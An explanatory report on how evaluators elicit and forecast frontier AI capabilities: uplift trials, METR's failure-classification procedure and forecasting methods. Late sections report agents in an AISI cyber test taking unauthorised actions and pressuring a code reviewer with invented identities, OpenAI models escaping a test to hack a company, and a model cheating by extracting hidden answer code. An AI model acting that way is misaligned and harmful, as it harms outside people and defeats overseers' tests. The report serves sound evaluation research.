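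Open-ended research, in which the agent has to decide what is worth investigating, is harder to score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies, and its authors judged that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same central limitations. They did not measure this, and a better model might use the time differently. The authors also mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. A test of such a product could understate what its developer, or someone who stole the weights, could do.

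A developer can therefore assume a competent coding agent in its central forecast and expect little further gain from today's elaborate research scaffolds. This conclusion applies to defined engineering tasks. The benchmarks do not measure whether a model could greatly accelerate AI progress, which is the threshold that worries regulators.

### From a model's score to a person's ability

Thresholds for weapons usually concern what a person can achieve with the model. Researchers call the improvement over ordinary tools uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as a ratio,

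*U* = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI),

where the people without AI may still use search engines and other common resources. If 5% of people succeed without AI and 10% with it, *U* is 2. If nobody succeeds without AI and some do with it, *U* is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has made a new group of people capable of harm. They recommend testing the AI alone as well, to see whether people add anything to its work or merely pass it on.

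*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always show. Two biology studies with models from about mid-2025 illustrate the problem. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems to solve at a computer and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results.

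Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 novices over eight weeks in a real laboratory, on tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. Pooling evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

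Several things could explain the difference between these studies. Laboratory work depends on manual skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Novices also struggle to notice when a model is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in the one task where they could check, but few of their participants had much experience.

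Users can also contribute to the elicitation gap. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using the same models. A better interface or more practice could therefore increase uplift without any change to the model. The laboratory study does not rule this out, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the study's results as a worst-case estimate.

Expert-level answers do not prove uplift either. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with and without an Amazon model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They gave some AI-assisted plans ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift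 only for radiological weapons. The participants produced only written plans, so even that result does not show that they could have carried one out.

### Other obstacles, and the distance to a threshold

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an actor's resources to a ladder and the point where harm becomes feasible to a gate. A model can add rungs, such as knowledge or working code, but it can't supply uranium or a laboratory. A state that already has those may need only the model's help to make harm feasible, whereas a novice with the same model remains far from that point.

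A made-up example shows how such obstacles limit the effect of a better score. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of producing a workable plan and, with such a plan, a 5% chance of completing the physical work, for an overall chance of 1%. A model that raises the chance of a workable plan to 80% raises the overall chance to 4%. Going from 80% to 90% adds only half a point, and even perfect planning can't raise the overall chance above 5%. Help with the physical work could raise the overall chance much further.

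An AI agent can often carry out a cyberattack without being held back by a human user. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial for the research organisation RAND in which 157 people attempted simulated attacks, half of them with chatbots from 2025. The gains were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

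*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process got stuck. The comparison shows that a finding of little uplift can go out of date within months, but not how much the scaffold contributed, because both the models and the software around them had changed.

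The importance of a gain also depends on where the model started. If a regulator sets a threshold at 50% success on some test, a 4-point gain takes a model at 48% over the threshold, while a 25-point gain leaves a model at 10% below it. The gpt-oss results are a less clear example. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry, so the fine-tuned gpt-oss model, which was about as capable as o3, may not have been far below the threshold. A few more points in biology could have mattered more than the same gain in cybersecurity, where the model could not complete any simulated attacks without hints.

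However, a test's pass mark may not match the point where danger begins. An attacker who can retry without being caught needs only one success. If attempts are independent, the rise from 5% to 30% in AISI's illustration increases the chance of at least one success in ten attempts from 40% to 97%. An attacker with only one chance against a well-defended network gets much less from the same model.

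The small uplift in the laboratory trial is weaker reassurance for a safety case than it may seem. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished the core tasks, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety studies should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, since missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They give a fivefold increase as an example. A regulator might reasonably choose a much smaller effect for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

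## How can evaluators tell how much they have missed?

A model that solves a task in a fair test is able to do it. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have failed because of a poor prompt, a small token budget or a tool that crashed. A test result is therefore a lower bound on the model's capability, but a safety case that argues a model is unable to do something needs an upper bound.

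Repeating a test in one set-up doesn't show what the model could do in a better one. Suppose a model fails all 30 attempts at a task. Its success rate in that set-up is probably below 10%, because a model that succeeded 10% of the time would fail 30 times in a row only about 4% of the time. But with a better scaffold the model might succeed half the time, and 300 more attempts with the old scaffold wouldn't reveal that.

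Evaluators can treat a result as close to an upper bound only if they can also show that they had at least as much skill, access and computing power as the people the safety case is about, and that no easy change would fix the remaining failures. The test tasks must also be no harder than the real activity. Even then, the bound holds only for those people, and only until better methods appear.

### METR's procedure for correcting a score

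In 2024, METR published guidelines for estimating what people could get a model to do with a moderate amount of further work. Evaluators who follow them do part of that work themselves and adjust the model's score to account for the rest.

Evaluators start with the best version of the model they can get. It needs enough fine-tuning to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent, and a scaffold that lets it reason step by step, run commands and keep track of long tasks. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluators use the one that scores highest.

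Next, they tune this set-up on development tasks, which they keep separate from the test tasks to avoid tricks that work only on the test. They read the records of failed attempts, fix the most important causes and try again. They can stop once they have fixed every trivial fault and dealt with all the major kinds of failure, or with the five most important if new kinds keep appearing.

The evaluators then run the test and sort the failures into three types:

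| Type of failure | How to recognise it | Example | Treatment on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An attentive person without special expertise could correct it, and the same correction works on nearly all tasks | The model refuses for ethical reasons, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and rerun the task, patch it and let the model continue, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real | It has no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after an honest effort to fix such failures on the development tasks |
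| Trade-off | A fix is easy for one task but may do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development tasks and leave what remains |

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 test tasks, and 15 of its 60 failures are spurious. Counting those 15 as successes gives a corrected score of 55%. If the evaluators instead fixed the faults behind those failures and reran the 15 tasks, the model might solve 9 of them, for a score of 49%. The first method is quicker and more cautious, but the second is more accurate.

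The result depends on how well the evaluators recognise fixable failures. Some failures that look real will turn out to be fixable once someone invents the right technique, as happened with step-by-step prompting, so the procedure leaves out most later gains. METR also described its recommendations as informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or tested whether the three types behave as it expected.

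Some results suggest that the evaluators have made mistakes. A low success rate on easy tasks may mean that the set-up is faulty. If the score is much higher on the development tasks than on the test, the evaluators have probably tuned too closely to the development tasks. If the score falls after they exclude or rerun certain attempts, they may have chosen those attempts to make the model look weaker. METR suggests that an outside reviewer read the records to confirm that the evaluators classified every failure correctly.

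At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. A second team can check this by trying to beat their score, and any improvement directly measures part of the elicitation gap. Evaluators can also compare their estimate with what users achieve later, though by then any harm may already have happened.

Another check uses a model whose hidden ability is known. Researchers train a "password-locked" model to perform poorly unless the prompt contains a password, then ask evaluators who don't have the password to recover the ability. If the model scores 10% without the password and 60% with it, and the evaluators raise its score to 50% without it, they have recovered four-fifths of the hidden ability. This check can't show whether the model has further abilities that the password doesn't unlock, and an ability that researchers deliberately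 locked may be easier to recover than one that is missing for some other reason.

### Whose efforts the test has to match

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation, which use much the same techniques. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning a model. Generalisation-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do by itself if inputs it encounters only after release unlock dangerous behaviour. In both cases, evaluators use a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous as the original. The stand-in is a red team playing the attacker in the first case and, in the second, a model built to behave as badly as the untrusted model plausibly could.

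Evaluators may miss capabilities because their elicitation methods are limited, or because the model notices that it is being tested and behaves differently. The limits of their methods matter more for later gains, which mostly come from people who write better scaffolds or find better ways to train. But the two causes are not fully separate, since a red team can measure only what the model does during the test.

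Evaluators should judge a red team mainly by comparing its labour and skill with the adversary's. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone terrorists likely to use a model and are individually more skilled. No red team can match the whole machine-learning research community. This gap matters most when researchers publish a better method after the test, because until then the contractors can read the same published research as the terrorists.

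Redwood Research proposes forecasting such improvements and repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods advance. Each test then covers a period short enough that evaluators can treat conditions as fixed. Repeating the tests helps mainly while the weights stay secure on the developer's servers, because once others have downloaded the model, a result showing greater danger can only serve as a warning.

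### Can a failed search ever be reassuring?

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on what a model can do. They point out that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited all of its capabilities. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error) in a security benchmark. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several.

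They also argue that testing the parts of a dangerous task separately is not enough. A model can learn from material in its prompt while it works, so one that narrowly fails every part might pick up what it lacks during a real attempt. Evaluators can't easily predict when this will happen.

Barnett and Thiergart themselves give much of the answer. To judge misuse, evaluators need to find only the capabilities that people could bring out, and evaluators can have advantages those people lack. They may be able to fine-tune a model that customers can only prompt, or work with a version that doesn't refuse because it has had no safety training. If a competent team with this access can't get a model to do something, a customer without it probably can't either.

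Both researchers accept this in principle but doubt that current tests meet the condition. Evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but a state may have specialists and methods that the public doesn't know about. Evaluators also lose their advantage in access if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. OpenAI was about to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b when it fine-tuned the model, so outsiders would soon have the same access as its testers, who could be ahead only in skill, money and data.

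The argument defeats any claim that nobody will ever get a dangerous capability out of a model, but it is much weaker against the claim that customers without the weights won't do so in the next six months. Developers can make this narrower claim in a safety case if they name the actors, describe the advantages the evaluators had over them and give a date for the next test. The gap may also shrink, since Barnett and Thiergart think future models trained as agents might depend less on scaffolds, though they consider this very uncertain.

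### How well do developers test?

An evaluator can have excellent access and still leave out simple steps. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best), but it believed that its elicitation gap was small. A critic who compared several developers' test reports thought this belief was in tension with Anthropic's earlier statements, and judged that the developers' elicitation of dangerous capabilities was generally quite basic.

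Anthropic could have measured the gap by rerunning some of the tests with these techniques, which require few resources, though it may have been right about the gap's size. Other participants in the debate argued that such tests should normally include fine-tuning on similar tasks, because researchers routinely do this when they want a model's best performance. One also proposed publishing two sets of results, one with the safeguards that customers would face and one for a thief who had the weights. A single score for a partly safeguarded model describes neither situation well.

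By 2026, outside evaluators sometimes had much better access. For METR's (2026) test of GPT-5.6 Sol before release, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version that apparently had fewer restrictions, the model's raw reasoning, and instructions for setting up its Codex scaffold. The raw reasoning lets evaluators see why an attempt failed, which they need to know to tell fixable failures from real ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a separate risk assessment.

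Other evaluators could not count on this. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models before release. A study by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, found that access varies enormously between countries, companies and individual agreements. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the study also found serious weaknesses in how companies and evaluators secure that access. These weaknesses matter for elicitation because a model without safeguards is more useful to an evaluator but also more dangerous if stolen.

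Outsiders often can't check how good a test was. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. To judge how much the evaluators might have missed, a regulator would need the unredacted evidence, including the records of failed attempts.

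*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for not testing models in Claude Code or Codex, which many programmers use and which the post credits with much of the practical progress during 2025. METR's February 2026 comparison partly answers this criticism, since neither product clearly beat METR's own scaffolds on its tasks. The criticism is stronger for very long tasks, because scaffolds may matter more there and METR had few such tasks to test. The post calls for new tasks that would take a person between 16 hours and five days.

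### Longer tasks and less certain scores

METR has since added new tasks, including some that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that have no single right answer. Even so, METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

When models were given the open-ended task of designing new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On another open-ended task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results could reflect real limits, but evaluators will also struggle to find out what they have missed on such tasks. An evaluator can try hundreds of prompts overnight to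 see which work best if software can check the answers, but only a few if an expert has to read every result. Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply to these tasks, because it needs a clear signal of success.

Time-horizon estimates for long tasks already have wide error bars. In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Under the rough conversion given earlier, a fivefold compute-equivalent gain lengthens a horizon about 2.7 times, which would take this model to about 13 hours, still inside the interval. An evaluator could easily miss a gain of that size by comparing two separately estimated horizons. To find out whether a new scaffold helps, the evaluator should therefore run the old and new scaffolds on the same tasks and compare the results task by task.

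Some of the uncertainty comes from the human completion times that models are compared with. METR's original analysis treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for error in those times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are thus a better guide to the pace of progress than to the exact level a model has reached, which is what matters for a capability threshold.

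Cheating can make a score hard to interpret even as a lower bound. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such an attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure ignores the possibility that it could have solved the task without cheating. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on this choice. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so the problem may be easing.

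A test can also become too easy. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. Once a model completes a test, better elicitation can't raise its score, so evaluators can't measure what a new scaffold or a larger budget adds. Until they build a harder test, which takes time, they have only a lower bound on the model's ability.

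### When elicitation is itself hazardous

To find out what a capable attacker could do, evaluators want to give a model the attacker's tools and remove its safeguards. This led to an incident at AISI in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given its agents access to the open internet during a cyber test and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to pressure the reviewer.

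The reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem on 28 July. It disclosed the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. By then it had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran, and reviewed how it designed them.

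Part of the cause was the kind of set-up mistake that METR's procedure is supposed to remove. In some runs, these mistakes led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more extreme methods, although some agents broke the rules even when they had the correct instructions. Checking that every task has a permitted solution would therefore make the tests safer and the scores more accurate.

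Developers have met the same difficulty. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security requirements, after tests led it to conclude that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Li (2026) reported this in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*, which also describes a July test from which two OpenAI models escaped and hacked another company. OpenAI acted without proof that Astra had reached the Critical level, because its tests could not establish a low enough upper bound. This is a sensible response when testing can provide only a lower bound. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI continued to assess the model under tighter restrictions on testing.

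Restricting an agent's internet access during testing can widen the elicitation gap. An agent that can't download a tool or look up a newly published flaw may do worse than it would for an attacker who doesn't impose those limits. Evaluators can reduce this loss by copying useful tools and documents into the test environment, but they have to guess in advance what the agent will need. They can also estimate the loss by running the agent on harmless tasks with and without open internet access and comparing the scores.

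## How can a forecast made before training include later gains?

Before training, a developer has no model to test, so it has to predict capability in steps:

1. The developer sets out the compute it plans to use and the algorithms and data it expects to have.
2. From these, it predicts the base model.
3. It adds the effect of the post-training it has planned.
4. It translates the result into capability at release, on the tasks that matter for a threshold.
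5. It adds later gains, for a stated actor over a stated period.

Forecasters can't complete the last step without specifying who will have access to the model and for how long. Paying customers might achieve only small capability gains in six months, while a state with stolen weights might achieve large ones in three years.

If the forecaster expresses each gain as a multiple of training compute, the chain becomes a sum:

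log₁₀ *E* = log₁₀ *C* + log₁₀ *A* + log₁₀ *P* + log₁₀ *G*.

*E* is the actor's final effective compute, *C* the planned training compute, *A* the factor for better algorithms and data, *P* the factor for planned post-training and *G* the factor for later gains. Compute-equivalent gains are a crude measure of many enhancements, but adding the base-10 logarithms makes errors easy to compare. A threefold error in any factor changes the total by about 0.5.

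| Link | What the forecaster can use | Where error enters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms | The developer's plans and small trial runs | A change that helped small models may help a large one more, or less |
| Base model | A curve fitted to the loss of smaller models | The trend can change, and the same loss can go with different skills |
| Planned post-training | Records from the developer's earlier models | A new method can make those records a poor guide |
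| Capability at release | The relation between general measures and the task of concern | The result depends on the scaffold, the token budget and the benchmark's ceiling |
| Later gains | Past rates of improvement | The data are poor, and theft can change who the actor is |

### Predicting the base model

Developers usually train a series of small models with the planned recipe and fit a curve to their losses. A common form is *L*(*C*) = *c*/*C*^*γ* + *h*, where *C* is compute and *h* is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the rest of the loss by the same proportion, so developers can use a few small runs to predict the loss of a large one as long as the recipe stays the same.

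Outsiders don't have these trial runs and must extrapolate from past progress over time, which is much riskier. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's loss would have fallen by about 0.03 in the roughly year and a half between the releases of o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but it fell by 0.141. OpenAI's staff may have predicted the larger drop from their small runs, but a regulator relying on public figures probably could not have, because OpenAI did not publish the series covering its later models until November 2026.

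A regulator could also have overestimated the compute used in training. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than five times a common estimate for GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵. If compute had followed the trend for notable models, growing 4.1-fold a year, it would have increased about 70-fold in the three years after GPT-4's release. Kaplan therefore credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability.

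Even a perfect forecast of loss does not specify which skills the model will have. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss.

### A forecast with two levels of elicitation

The Apollo Research forecast mentioned at the start of this report is one of the few that treat elicitation explicitly. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. They first fitted a straight line to the best models' Elo ratings over time. These ratings come from a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score.

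The researchers chose this method after comparing six on older data. They sorted 38 models by release date, fitted each method to the earlier models and predicted the scores of the best later ones. Predicting Elo from release date, and then the score from Elo, gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. Replacing Elo with a summary of benchmark results lowered the error to 8.2 points, but they chose Elo because almost every frontier model had a rating. Methods that started from training compute had larger errors, of 10.5 to 19.7 points. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the comparison shows little about forecasts a year ahead.

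The low-elicitation forecast used 17 models in one simple scaffold that had a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. The high-elicitation forecast added the best public results. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation.

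The high forecast was fairly close. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below it. The low forecast was far too low. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, solved about 67% with only a command line, 13 points above the figure predicted for the following January. Differences between the scaffolds are unlikely to explain so large a miss.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their data came mostly from models that improved through pretraining, and that reasoning models might progress faster. The error therefore probably arose at the third link of the chain, planned post-training, because developers had trained their models to do much of what used to require elaborate scaffolds. The high forecast may have been slightly too high because its curve assumed that a perfect score was possible. Ho and colleagues point out that faulty questions limit the highest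 achievable score on some benchmarks.

The forecast gap between the two levels was 33 points. Even between the older Claude model in its bare scaffold and the newer one in Anthropic's own set-up, the difference is only 14 points, and part of that comes from the change of model. A forecaster who had predicted the release score correctly and then added 33 points for better scaffolds would have counted much of the gain from scaffolds twice.

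On Cybench, the two forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues attribute the small gap to how little effort people had spent on eliciting Cybench performance. A small gap on a dangerous task may likewise mean only that few people have tried hard to elicit the capability, or that those who have don't publish their results.

Ho and colleagues found that a forecast extrapolated from their broad capability index in September 2024 would also have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier after that point was a reasoning model. In simulated data, they could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but their method also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no change. An alarm could therefore justify reviewing a forecast, but not replacing it.

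### Predicting what an enhancement will add to a larger model

The gain from a technique often changes with the strength of the model. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) offer a way to predict this change from the many public models, without training new ones. They assume that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but that a given level of capability leads to the same performance in every family.

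Their method has three parts. They collect standard benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families and reduce them to a few underlying measures, *S*. One such measure explains nearly 80% of the variation, and three explain about 97%. Within a family, each measure rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute:

*S* ≈ *θ* log *C* + *ν*,

where *θ* and *ν* depend on the family. Finally, they fit an S-shaped curve that predicts success on a harder task from *S*. To study an enhancement, they fit one curve to results without it and another to results with it. The distance between the curves is the predicted gain at each level of capability.

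A single test is not enough, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the log-odds of success are −3 + *S* without a technique and −4 + 2*S* with it.

| Capability, *S* | Success without the technique | Success with it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| 2 | 27% | 50% | 23 |
| 3 | 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 5 | 88% | 99.8% | 12 |

Someone who tried the technique only on the weakest model would conclude that it was useless. A forecaster with results from several models below *S* = 2 could fit both lines and predict the large gain at *S* = 3 and the smaller gain at *S* = 5, where little room for improvement remains.

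Ruan and colleagues tested this on school maths problems. They fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and predicted the results of 30 models trained with more. The predictions were accurate both for step-by-step reasoning and for a version that samples five chains of reasoning and combines their answers. The gain from step-by-step reasoning grew much more with capability than the extra gain from sampling. Improvements in general knowledge and programming ability predicted large gains from step-by-step reasoning, but improvements in common-sense reasoning did not necessarily.

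The method passed some harder tests too. It predicted GPT-4's overall scores on two sets of agent tasks from the results of weaker models. The researchers also published the formulas for some predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 new models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions were accurate on the tasks they showed. This partly addresses Yudkowsky's remark, since ability on several of the tasks had seemed to appear suddenly.

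For an untrained model, however, the forecaster must first predict *S*, and any error in that prediction carries over into the predicted gain. The method also needs results for the enhancement on a range of models, so a developer can use it to predict how a scaffold that exists today will affect a model trained next year, but not to predict the effect of a scaffold invented two years from now. It therefore improves the forecast for release day and part of the allowance for missed capability, but forecasters still need cruder methods to account for later inventions.

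### How fast do later gains arrive?

The most direct attempt to estimate a yearly rate is *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a draft by Lifland, Becker and Campos for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI. They added more techniques to the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues and put them in order of date. They wanted to know how much more capable an open or stolen model becomes as people apply techniques invented after its release. This is different from overall AI progress, which also includes new models.

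They first reduced each gain to a guess for an "average task", since published results tend to come from the tasks a technique suits best. For web browsing, they reduced a gain of 20 on question answering to 8. They then accounted for overlap between techniques by raising the smaller gain to a power below 1 before multiplying. For example, they added Toolformer's gain of 7 to a running total of 9 for tools by raising the 7 to the power of 0.3, which gives 9 × 7^0.3 ≈ 16 instead of 63.

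They combined the five categories of enhancement in a similar way. The largest category counts in full, and each smaller one is raised to a power 0.6 times the previous power. The formula gives a combined gain of about 45,000 times for the late 2023 totals in their table, while plain multiplication would give about 860 million. A line fitted to the totals over time rises tenfold a year.

That rate depends heavily on the 0.6, which Lifland and colleagues chose by judgement. Values from 0.3 to 0.8 give rates from 4 to 40 times a year. One of the few combined results they found implies a value above 0.8. On HotpotQA, ReAct gave a gain of about 4 and the search agent LATS about 400, and together they gave about 1,850, slightly more than the product. The researchers conclude that the data are insufficient, ask readers not to take the figure too seriously, and call for experiments that hold the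 base model fixed and measure performance directly.

An estimate of 10 times a year is probably too high for a model released now. It includes gains from solved examples in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning and training to follow instructions, but developers now build most of that in before release. Published techniques also used more and more run-time compute over the period, which biased the estimate upward, though Lifland and colleagues thought the enhancements they had missed would roughly offset this. They also expected diminishing returns for any one model, and argued that no enhancement could in practice make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

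Rates of algorithmic progress rest on more data, but they measure something else.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | About 10 (4 to 40) | Enhancements published from 2020 to 2023, for various base models |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | About 6 (1 to 50) | Better algorithms and data in newly trained models |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | About 9 (3 to 40) | The same, for whichever models used compute best |
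| Successive releases of Qwen Code and Claude Code | No clear gain | Scaffold updates for a fixed model on bug fixing |

Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would raise their capability index by about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stayed constant, compared with 0.55 for all progress at the frontier. The range around the sixfold figure is wide mostly because it is uncertain how much extra compute alone improves a model. Estimating that effect from Meta's Llama 2 models gives a yearly factor of 4, while using Llama 3.1 gives 20.

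The owner of a finished model can use only part of this progress. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, better pretraining data gave a much larger gain than better model recipes, but the owner can't redo an existing model's pretraining on different text. The owner can use new methods of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompting, but nobody has measured well how much these contribute to the sixfold figure. Using 6 as the yearly rate for later gains would therefore usually overstate them.

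Differences in scale can also bias estimates of efficiency gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it. The new algorithms seem about 3.3 times as efficient. But with only the company's 2025 compute of 10²⁵ operations, they might do as well as the old algorithms with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5 times. The 3.3 figure suits a forecast for a larger planned model, while the 2.5 figure is closer to what matters for later gains, because a finished model's pretraining compute can't grow. Davidson guesses that the rumoured efficiency gains of 10 times a year at AI companies are, like the 3.3 figure, measured at the larger scale.

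Regulation could also change the rate. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning and use the wait to find better training methods. If that happened, a rate measured before the limit would be too low after it.

### Do existing models hold large untapped ability?

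If today's models can already do far more than anyone has got them to do, one new idea could produce a large gain all at once, and a smooth yearly rate would be the wrong assumption. People who doubt this often cite METR's 2024 experiment, in which OpenAI's post-training raised the score by 26 points and METR's work on the scaffold raised it by 8. If expert effort adds so little, they argue, even the best scaffold available in three years may improve a model less than its developer could with six more months of training.

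METR's 2026 comparison of commercial and simple scaffolds supports the view that commercial scaffolds don't help models solve harder tasks, except perhaps on very long projects. Critics of this view argue that METR doesn't specialise in building coding agents, and that companies that do would have no customers if their scaffolds added nothing. But customers may pay for a scaffold because it is convenient, even if it doesn't help the model solve harder tasks.

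The case for untapped ability is stronger for further training than for prompts and scaffolds. Someone who had tested only prompts and scaffolds on GPT-4o would have seen little sign that o3 would score 22 index points higher. Because of gains like this in reasoning models, some doubters came to believe that base models had abilities that only further training could bring out. How much untapped ability remains is unknown, and developers who now spend heavily on reinforcement learning may already have brought out much of it.

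Untapped capability would be harder to control if scaffolds could release it, because anyone can easily copy a scaffold and use it with open models already in circulation. Training takes more skill and compute, at least for the first group to succeed. The comparison with a developer's next model is also less reassuring if that model has strong safeguards, because an attacker may prefer to keep improving an old one that has none.

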